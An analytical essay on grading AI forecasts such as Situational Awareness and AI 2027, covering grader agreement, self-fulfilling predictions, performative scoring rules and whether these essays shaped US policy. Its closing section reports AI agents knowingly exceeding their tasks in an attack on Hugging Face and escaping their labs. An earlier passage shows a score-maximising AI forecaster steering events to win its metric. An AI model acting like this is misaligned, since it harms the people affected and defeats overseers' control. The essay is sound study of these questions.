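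Language models make it easy to grade a whole essay. Claude could work through claims that would take a volunteer days, and Harris could ask it to check again. But Harris also supplied the prompts and framing and revised the presentation over several rounds, and a less scrupulous person could keep revising until the verdicts looked right. After one commenter objected that a revenue figure within a factor of two of the forecast hardly deserved to be called the "clearest miss", Harris softened the wording, which was probably an improvement even though the evidence hadn't changed.

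A second model gives less protection against error than a second person might, because both models may rely on the same search results. The gradings by Harris and Edison show how one argument can spread. In March, Claude replied to huw on Harris's page that DeepSeek had made real architectural advances, citing the research group Epoch AI. It also argued that cheap, widely available AI weakened the link between computing power and geopolitical power. Ten weeks later Edison, who had read that discussion and drafted with Claude's help, made both points in similar words. The two verdicts against Aschenbrenner's forecast about open source therefore rest mostly on the same argument.

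Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies whose revenue and progress the forecasts concern. Nothing in either grading suggests that this affected a verdict, and a grader can check by giving the same instructions to models from several companies. Repeating the instructions on one model measures only its consistency, since it may misread a claim the same way every time. Measuring accuracy requires old forecasts with settled answers that the model hasn't seen. Kurzweil's statements would be a poor choice because the human verdicts on them have been public for years.

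### Making verdicts easier to trust

The list of claims should be drawn up before anyone collects evidence. Someone who won't be grading can copy the claims out word for word, with their dates. To avoid favouring the easy ones, each camp could name the ten claims it considers most important, and a random draw could supply the rest. Armstrong began with a random draw when he graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions himself. For the full study, he gave each volunteer the 172 statements in a different random order. This mattered because only 9 of the 18 volunteers delivered, and a fixed order would have left the end of the list with few verdicts.

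Several people should grade without seeing one another's answers. Luu partly did this by not reading other evaluations of forecasting methods until he had graded the predictions and written nearly all of his review. Graders would recognize an essay as famous as Aschenbrenner's even with his name hidden. But one team could write down what happened in AI during 2026 without knowing which forecasts are being tested, and another could compare that account with the claims.

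Results should be reported with a measure of how much the graders agreed, because an average rating in the middle of the scale can mean either that everyone was undecided or that two groups were sure of opposite answers. In his study of the predictions for 2019, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the 34 volunteers' ratings for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half said "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97. The highest was 1.7, for a statement that computing would be so widespread that a student without a computer would rarely have a problem.

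With simple verdicts, some agreement comes from chance. If two graders each call 80% of claims "on track", they will agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of them even if they assign the verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

If two graders agree on 80% of the claims and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is $(0.80-0.68)/(1-0.68)\approx0.38$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

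Forecasters should be able to reply once the blind verdicts are in. Kurzweil thought some critics were ignorant of the technology, and a commenter on Armstrong's study proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence to see how many verdicts changed. Publishing the verdicts from before and after the reply would separate errors of fact from differences in generosity.

Graders should also publish their working. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that a spreadsheet error produced the well-known finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from non-experts'. The main clue was that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts.

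Delisle's audit needs the same kind of check. He estimates that better algorithms had multiplied the effect of computing power by 3.5 to 10 since GPT-4, and converts this to 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year by spreading it over 15 months. But GPT-4 came out 27 months before the audit, and some of the techniques he counts are from the later part of that period. Spread over 27 months, the gains are about 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, below the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner forecast. Secret techniques at the leading companies could make up the difference. Still, Edison's "on track" verdict for computing power and algorithms relies on this audit, so it may repeat the error.

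Edison's most useful contribution is a list of conditions for reversing verdicts, published before the evidence comes in. Edison will change the verdict on the college graduate forecast to "Wrong" if, by the end of 2026, the best models can't complete most representative entry-level office tasks without a person cleaning up afterwards. This test is sensible, but much harder than the benchmark scores used to rate the claim "on track". The scaling forecast becomes "Wrong" if the next generation of models falls more than one order of magnitude below the trend, or if a major lab publicly abandons scaling. One order of magnitude is a year of progress at Aschenbrenner's rate, so models could run ten months late without changing the verdict.

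Edison promises such conditions for each verdict but omits them for four of the eight claims, those about investment, a government project, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence. The conditions given also don't cover when "on track" becomes "right". For investment, a grader could fill both gaps using Aschenbrenner's forecast of about $500 billion worldwide in 2026, doubling every year. The claim could count as right if investment in 2027 reaches $1 trillion, wrong if it stays below $500 billion, and late if it falls in between.

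## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

Graders who fix the claims, wording and deadlines in advance still assume, when they compare a forecast with what happened, that the forecast did not affect the outcome. Merton (1948) points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, but predicting that a bank will fail can make it fail.

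Merton, a sociologist, uses an imaginary bank to show how a prediction can make itself true. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but a rumour of insolvency spreads and so many depositors withdraw their money that the bank becomes insolvent. He also imagines two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. People who made such predictions can then cite events as proof that they were right, and Merton calls the result a "reign of error". In a footnote he describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true.

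Merton uses "self-fulfilling" only for beliefs that were false at first. Forecasters need a broader meaning, because publishing a forecast can also raise the chance of an event from, say, 60% to 70%. In this broader sense, a forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. The AI race essays and the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s are suspected cases.

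### Forecasts that stay right after publication

According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed in a study of election polls that a correct public forecast can exist, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* showed the same in a model of a commodity market.

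Write $r(p)$ for the chance of the event once a forecaster has published the probability $p$. The forecast is still accurate after publication if

$$p=r(p).$$

Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point* of $r$. At least one exists if $r$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance jump. The chance can't be below 0 or above 1, so $r(p)-p$ is zero or positive at $p=0$ and zero or negative at $p=1$, and it must equal zero at one of those points or somewhere between them. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

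The theorem shows that an accurate forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know $r$, including how much people will believe the forecast. Suppose $r(p)=0.9-0.7p$ when people fully believe a warning, so the accurate forecast is 53%. If they respond only half as strongly, $r(p)=0.9-0.35p$ and the accurate forecast is 67%. If the forecaster publishes 53% in the mistaken belief that everyone will trust it, the true chance is about 71%.

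In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

When people act only once a forecast crosses a threshold, the probability of the outcome does not change continuously with the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if the published chance of a Covid surge exceeds 50%, and the surge comes if and only if they don't. Any forecast above 50% is then wrong because no surge comes, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because one does.

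Perdomo shows that forecasters can get round this by randomising. In the Covid example, a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it would see a surge about half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average. His theorem holds however abruptly people's response changes with the forecast, as long as the outcome stays within fixed bounds. But the forecaster has to learn from many rounds in which people respond to a given forecast in the same way, and the remaining error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. Nobody can publish hundreds of versions of *AI 2027* and see how the world responds to each. The guarantee also requires the grader to treat nearly equal forecasts alike, since a grader who separated 50% from 50.1% would notice that every surge followed the lower number.

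### What the Brier score rewards

The Brier score is proper only if the forecast doesn't change the probability of the event. The table compares two invented examples, a self-fulfilling forecast with $r(p)=0.1+0.7p$ and a warning that people heed with $r(p)=0.9-0.7p$, where $r(p)$ is the probability of the event after a forecast of $p$ is published.

| Published forecast | Self-fulfilling: chance | Expected Brier score | Heeded warning: chance | Expected Brier score |
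|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.22 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 53% | 47% | 0.25 | 53% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.23 | 27% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 |

In the self-fulfilling case only 1/3 is accurate, and its expected score is $\tfrac13\times\tfrac23\approx0.22$. Publishing 0% gives 0.10, even though the true chance is then 10%. Publishing 100% also beats the accurate forecast, although it is 20 points too high. The expected score has the same two parts as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, but now both depend on the forecast:

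$$E[B]=(p-r(p))^2+r(p)\,(1-r(p)).$$

The first part of the score penalises inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Publishing 0% adds 0.01 for inaccuracy but lowers the unpredictability part from 0.22 to 0.09, so the rule rewards forecasters more for influencing the event than for forecasting it accurately.

In the warning case, the best possible forecast is about 52%, with an expected score of 0.249. A forecaster who perfectly understands both the danger and the public's response therefore scores almost the same as someone who knows nothing about the subject and says 50%, which gets 0.25. The most effective warning, a forecast of 100%, cuts the chance to 20% but scores 0.80, which is much worse. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public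 health measures and looks wrong afterwards largely because of them.

Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a predicted traffic jam are hermits. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was possible. In such cases, a correct forecast shows that people trusted the forecaster, but it isn't evidence that the forecaster understood the subject.

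Several forecasts can also be accurate at once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with

$$r(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would be accurate once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although depositors would be much better off with the first. A forecast of 100% has the best expected score, 0.054, and makes a run about 95% likely. An AI that aimed only to optimize its expected Brier score would therefore publish 100% and probably ruin the bank.

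### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name *performative prediction*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says it arises whenever a model's predictions concern people, because people can respond to them. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues distinguish two goals for a forecaster. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other number would score better given the chance that results from publishing it. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it gets the best score when the forecaster also accounts for how each possible forecast would change that chance. With the Brier score, stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the self-fulfilling example, 1/3 is stable and 0 is optimal. In the warning example, 53% is stable and 52% is optimal.

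Forecasters can often reach a stable forecast by repeatedly publishing the chance that their last forecast produced. In the warning example, a forecaster who starts at 90% next publishes 27%, then 71%, 40% and 62%, and eventually settles near 53%. In the bank example, the starting point determines which accurate forecast the forecaster reaches. Starting just below 60% leads down to 10%, and starting just above it leads up to 90%.

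Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule can't remove the problem in general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best answer when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 100%, there is some response $r$ for which another forecast scores better than that fixed point. This holds even if the chance moves by less than the forecast does, so that only one accurate forecast exists.

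They also show that such cases are the norm. They assume a smooth scoring rule and draw $r$ at random from smooth functions in such a way that no particular value or slope has a positive probability. The probability that an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is also the best-scoring one is then zero. For the Brier score, the reason is short. At a fixed point, raising the forecast slightly changes the expected score at the rate

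$$r'(p)\,(1-2p),$$

where $r'(p)$ is the slope of $r$. This is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. In every other case the forecaster can gain by moving up or down a little.

Their limits on the size of the error are more reassuring. If the slope of $r$ is never steeper than $s$ in either direction, the best-scoring forecast under the Brier rule satisfies

$$|p-r(p)|\le s\,\bigl|p-\tfrac12\bigr|\le \tfrac{s}{2}.$$

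If raising the published number by 10 points moves the event's chance by at most 2 points, then $s$ is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 10 points. An obscure blogger's influence is close to zero, so a grader can ignore it, but the problem matters for the few forecasts that governments, investors or armies read.

For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on $s$, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. But any such rule must reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, even such extreme rules can't make the error arbitrarily small. Forecasts about AI and world power often have at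 least three possible outcomes, such as American dominance, Chinese dominance or neither.

To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes each. Under the Brier rule, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from publishing it averaged 0.10. In these toy worlds, the forecaster knew the response $r$ exactly and cared only about the score. An author who writes to change policy will try to steer events anyway, and may willingly accept a bad score to do so.

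Accuracy isn't a sufficient standard either. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable forecast can have the worst expected score of any forecast. In a simple example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but gets an expected score of 0.25, the worst available. Publishing 0% or 100% makes the predicted outcome almost certain and gets 0.01. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has made the future easier to predict.

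### What a fair verdict would need

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90% chance of a military clash over AI, the chance afterwards is 27%, and no clash happens. The Brier score is 0.81. A fair grade also depends on $r_0$, the chance of a clash if the forecaster had published nothing. If $r_0$ was 90%, the forecaster was right and publishing the forecast reduced the chance to 27%, but if $r_0$ was already 27%, publishing had no effect and the forecast was much too high.

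Peace had a 73% chance under both explanations, so the outcome can't show which is right. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a thousand published warnings would be followed by clashes about 27% of the time under either explanation. The grader would need similar cases in which nobody published anything. The risk in those cases, $r_0$, is not the same as $r(0)$, the risk after someone publishes "0%", because that reassurance may have effects of its own.

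White trade unionists in Merton's day excluded Black workers because they believed them to be strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many Black workers with little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs. Merton reports that the strikebreaking virtually disappeared where unions later admitted Black workers, and this comparison showed that the belief had produced its own evidence. Someone grading AI strategy essays can't make a similar comparison, because they can observe only the world in which the essays were published.

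A grader judging whether a forecast changed its own outcome has to say whether the comparison is with a history without that one forecast or without the whole camp that made similar arguments. If Aschenbrenner had never written *Situational Awareness*, others would have made some of the same arguments, and officials might have heard them a few months later, so the outcome could have been much the same. It could have been very different without the whole race camp.

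Scorers can still make a rough allowance for influence. Suppose a forecaster gave a clash a 90% chance and a sceptic gave it 30%, both meaning the chance without publication. If no clash follows and publication had no effect, that outcome was $0.7/0.1$, or 7, times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the forecaster's. If publication lowered the chance of a clash by 10 percentage points on either view, the ratio is $0.8/0.2$, or 4 to 1. At 20 points it is 3 to 1. A modest influence therefore weakens the evidence against the forecaster but doesn't cancel it. Forecasters who say their warning worked should state how many percentage points they think it took off the chance of a clash.

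### Sealing the forecast

A forecaster could deposit the forecast with a trustee and open it only after the deadline. If nobody else knows what it contains, it can't affect the event, and the ordinary Brier score is proper again. The trustee should also record how many forecasts each person deposits, so that nobody can seal two opposite ones and reveal only the one that proved right.

A sealed forecast, however, can't warn readers, and they can't criticise it or plan around it until it is too late. For forecasts about war or AGI, this defeats the main reason to make them. Secrecy is also hard to keep, because forecasters talk to colleagues, advise governments and invest money, and each of these can let their beliefs affect events while the document stays sealed.

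Organisers could seal the forecasts for, say, 20 of 40 comparable yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, and publish the rest. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would give an estimate of the influence of publication. But with chances near 50%, luck alone would typically shift that difference by about 16 percentage points. It would also be hard to find 40 comparable questions about great-power rivalry whose answers don't affect each other.

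According to Boeken and colleagues, some Covid forecasters avoided having to keep their forecasts secret by predicting only a short time ahead, so that new health measures would hardly affect the numbers before the deadline. The same approach would suit forecasts of next month's benchmark scores, but not Aschenbrenner's forecasts of government projects, which take years to build.

### Stating both cases

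A forecaster can also publish two probabilities, one that applies if people heed the warning and one that applies if they ignore it. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for several levels of pollution. This solves the problem completely for the Covid forecast, because "a surge is certain without distancing and will not happen with it" is true whatever officials decide.

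Boeken and colleagues prove that if a grader knows only which things influence which, a correct two-case forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the event solely through the response it names. This is a strict condition. A race forecast might persuade Washington to start a government project, but it might also attract investors, draw engineers to AI companies or alarm Beijing. The forecaster would have to name every important response, and four yes-or-no responses make sixteen cases.

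A correct forecast may then exist, but the forecaster may still have no incentive to report it. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 90% if the government ignores a warning and 20% if it acts. An honest forecaster publishes both numbers, the government acts, and the expected Brier score is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. A dishonest forecaster publishes 90% for both cases, so the government sees no reason to act, and the expected score improves to 0.09. Nobody tests the false forecast about what happens if the government acts, just as nobody tests an expert's lie about the developer whom a manager doesn't hire. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee honesty for every way people might respond if it gives some correct forecasts better expected scores than others. This holds even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names.

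They offer two repairs. One is to pay forecasters according to how well things turn out for the person they advise. In the example, the honest forecaster would then earn the reward 80% of the time and the dishonest one 10%. If the best option is known to beat the second-best by at least some minimum, the payer can add an accuracy bonus that is too small to make lying worthwhile. But paying for good results requires agreement on what a good result is. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, while *AI 2027* describes the race itself as dangerous, so people who hold these two views would want to pay for different outcomes.

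The other repair is to score only the inaccuracy, $(p-r(p))^2$, and leave out the unpredictability. In the self-fulfilling example, the accurate forecast of 1/3 would then get a perfect 0 and the steering forecast of 0% would get 0.01. Since nobody observes $r(p)$, the grader has to estimate this quantity from $n$ outcomes that follow the same forecast and the same response. If the event happens in a share $\hat p$ of them, the estimate is

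$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The formula divides by zero when there is only one outcome. A hospital that makes thousands of similar predictions can use it, but someone forecasting the events of 2027 can't.

Other researchers change the setting in which forecasts are made. In work by Hudson (2025), cited by Boeken and colleagues, several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Both approaches need an organiser who can set the rules before anyone publishes a forecast.

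Two-case forecasts are still the best of these remedies for authors who want to influence policy, because they show readers how much difference the author thinks their choice would make. They also leave the author fewer excuses. An author who publishes only "90%" can claim to have been right if the disaster happens, or to have helped prevent it if it doesn't. Suppose the author instead gives 90% if the government ignores the warning and 20% if it acts. The author then can't claim to have been right if the government acts and the disaster still happens, or to have helped prevent it if the government does nothing and no disaster comes.

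### Grading the reasoning

Grading the argument instead of the outcome would give the right verdict on the rumour about Merton's bank. The rumour came true, but an auditor checking the bank's books on Wednesday morning would have found that the bank was solvent and the rumour baseless. An auditor could also confirm that a heeded warning had been justified, even though the disaster never came. For an AI forecast, graders would check whether its premises, such as how many chips China could buy or what officials had said about AGI, were true on the day of publication.

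Scoring a forecast on its arguments and premises, rather than its outcome, gives up the test against reality. The experts in Tetlock's study had plausible arguments, many from long experience, and still barely beat chance. Judges also tend to favor arguments they already believe, so a panel from one camp would give the other camp low marks whatever happened. And confirming that a premise was true on the day of publication doesn't show how strongly a government will react to it, which is often the most uncertain part of a forecast about states.

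Reciprocal scoring could make such judgments more disciplined. The method rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median and needs no outcome, so organisers could ask directly for $r_0$: "How likely was a government AGI project by 2028 if Aschenbrenner had published nothing?" The answers would show what careful people believe would have happened without the publication, but no later event could correct a mistake that both groups shared.

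## Whether the race essays shaped policy

Some people think that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* helped start the race they describe. The notes to a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, list both as scenarios that "hyperstition the race", that is, make it real by telling stories about it. If that is right, crediting Aschenbrenner with foreseeing the race is like crediting whoever started the rumour about Merton's bank with foreseeing the bank's failure. *AI 2027* might instead have frightened people into slowing down, in which case its forecast would turn out wrong because they listened.

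*AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope their story doesn't come true. But a forecast can help bring about an event its author wants to prevent, so their intentions don't settle whether the forecast could be self-fulfilling.

### What would count as influence

Many events will follow any widely read essay, so the order of events proves little. A claim of influence becomes convincing if it meets four conditions:

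- A record shows that someone with a part in the decision had read the forecast.
- The decision borrows wording or proposals that weren't already in circulation.
- The decision came after the forecast, and soon enough for the forecast to have mattered.
- Nothing already under way would have been enough to produce the same decision.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Let $r_0$ again be the chance without publication, and $r$ the chance after it. Assume that publication never prevented a decision that officials would otherwise have made. Once they have made it, the chance that they wouldn't have done so without the forecast is

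$$\frac{r-r_0}{r}.$$

If an essay raised the chance of a decision from 30% to 45% and the decision was then made, there is a one in three chance that the essay made the difference. The essay would have to more than double the chance of the decision to be the more likely explanation. A forecast can also bring a decision forward by a few months without changing whether it happens, which is a weaker claim and easier to believe.

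### *Situational Awareness* in Washington

Aschenbrenner's essay reached people in Washington quickly. By August 2024, two months after it appeared, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, had criticised its assumptions on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Ivanka Trump, whose father was running for president, shared it in September. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security problems of a national AI project, cites her post and the essay side by side. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, credits Aschenbrenner with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C.", though the phrase comes from the headline of a profile about his hedge fund. This evidence shows that people close to power knew the essay, but it doesn't identify a decision that the essay changed.

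The best candidate for a policy proposal shaped by the race essays is a recommendation from November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the Commission's top recommendation. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders.

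The recommendation came five months after the essay, which is consistent with influence. The proposal also resembles the joint venture through defence contracts that Aschenbrenner had described. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project was much older than the essay. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The Commission also defines AGI differently from Aschenbrenner. Its definition requires systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, while he asks whether a system can do the work of an AI researcher.

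The Commission says the chapter draws on consultations with experts, open sources, and a February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The hearing took place four months before the essay appeared, but the consultations and open sources could have included the essay. The chapter's key findings on AI cover chips, cloud computing, models and data. None of them mentions AGI, so the top recommendation doesn't follow from them, and the idea must have come from somewhere else.

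Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he "put this idea on the table". He argued that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time and shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. He cited both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as examples of the government reaching a goal through contracts with industry. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner in the published excerpt, which Axios had condensed. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Kuiken may well have read the essay, but until he or someone who worked with him says so, the recommendation meets the condition on timing and only part of the condition on borrowing.

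Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap*, a month after the Commission's report, that the case for racing to superintelligence was gaining influence in American politics. They cited the Commission's recommendation as their example, but thought the view had "not yet significantly influenced" military and industrial policy. Most politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to one system. Any effect the essays had was more likely on the shift from general rivalry to a race for AGI than on the rivalry itself.

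### A rivalry older than the essay

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American companies could let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, twenty months before Aschenbrenner published.

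After ChatGPT came out, three further ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner's essay contains all three. Transformer credits them to a wider group that included Schmidt, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the research organisations RAND and CSET. The foundation that funded RAND and CSET is also Transformer's main funder, so this account is at least not convenient for that funder.

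The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner had used the same comparison, but the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, so officials there could have made the comparison without his essay. The order directs the training of scientific models on federal data and supercomputers. It does not set up anything like the secure AGI project that Aschenbrenner forecast. That same month, the Commission's next annual report urged a large initiative on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

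Much of the policy since then has contradicted Aschenbrenner's advice. Dubach found that Washington had loosened its chip controls, and the leading labs haven't merged. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. The Trump administration's early record also doesn't support a forum commenter's guess, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, that Ivanka Trump's post might matter more than the Commission's report, given how much her father values personal loyalty.

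In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what the American side calls superintelligence, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that Washington would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. The dialogue partly fits *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once the United States had a secure lead, though he didn't propose talks between near equals.

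A race would also require China to be pursuing AGI. Its main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI, and Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power, which a state AGI project would need. The forum thread *Gwern on creating your own AI race* includes a contrary report from a visitor to Beijing in 2024, who heard of national plans to build data centres and make chips domestically. The export controls are enough to explain those plans without any influence from American essays.

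A little evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects Chinese debate. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. The remark describes the influence that a self-fulfilling race would require, but it comes from one person and concerns a government document that may owe nothing to either essay.

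### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has the best-documented reader, Vice President JD Vance. He told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, a remark the newsletter Faster, Please! highlighted. The interview took place in Rome around the time of Pope Leo's inaugural Mass, and Catholic World Report covered it in *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) on 21 May, seven weeks after the scenario came out. Douthat had published his interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), on 15 May.

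Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI. Readers of *AI 2027* drew opposite conclusions from this answer. Some thought the scenario had failed because its plot about a Chinese rival had overshadowed its warning. Others were impressed that a vice president had treated a pause as an open question, since Washington usually responds to a new technology by trying to beat China at it.

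The second reading seems a little better, since Vance could have learned to worry about China from almost anyone in Washington, while few people there were talking about a pause. But nobody knows how he would have answered if he hadn't read the scenario. If he did take its warning seriously, the Action Plan his administration published two months later shows little sign of it.

### Incidents and the calls to slow down

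*AI 2027* can only be self-defeating if someone slows down because of it. The calls to slow down came in 2026, first in the July letter from lab employees and then from the heads of the labs. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Dean W. Ball, who signed the employees' letter, as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's.

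On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee, and published his remarks as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He didn't mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute talk. He based his case on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents knowingly exceeded their task. He gave about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated their own research by the end of 2028. He asked for more transparency, and for the companies to cut AI research from around half of their computing power to, for example, 10%.

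The evidence he chose supports the rival explanation, that incidents caused the pauses. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and within about four weeks it announced that it had paused some of its training. *AI 2027* had been public for 72 weeks by then. If the scenario alone had prompted the pause, and the announcement had been equally likely in any of those weeks, the chance of it falling in the last four would have been only about 6%. OpenAI's September pause also came within days after one of its agents escaped.

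Politicians were also reacting to events and insiders. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders invited Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack, to brief senators. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) named the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as the latest reason for lawmakers' demands. When Kokotajlo spoke before the New York City Council in October, RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) linked the scrutiny of AI companies to disclosures that models had acted without authorisation. The Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, counted 13 disclosed escapes by the end of September: five at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta.

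Still, the Hugging Face attack was open to interpretation. Engineers could have treated it as a badly configured test, fixed the configuration and carried on. People who had spent a year arguing about *AI 2027* were more ready to see it as an early case of AI systems pursuing their own goals, and Kokotajlo presented it that way to the senators. The forecast may have made the response stronger, even if it could not have caused one by itself. This is plausible, but the forecast's effect is hard to separate from that of other writing about AI risk, much of it older.

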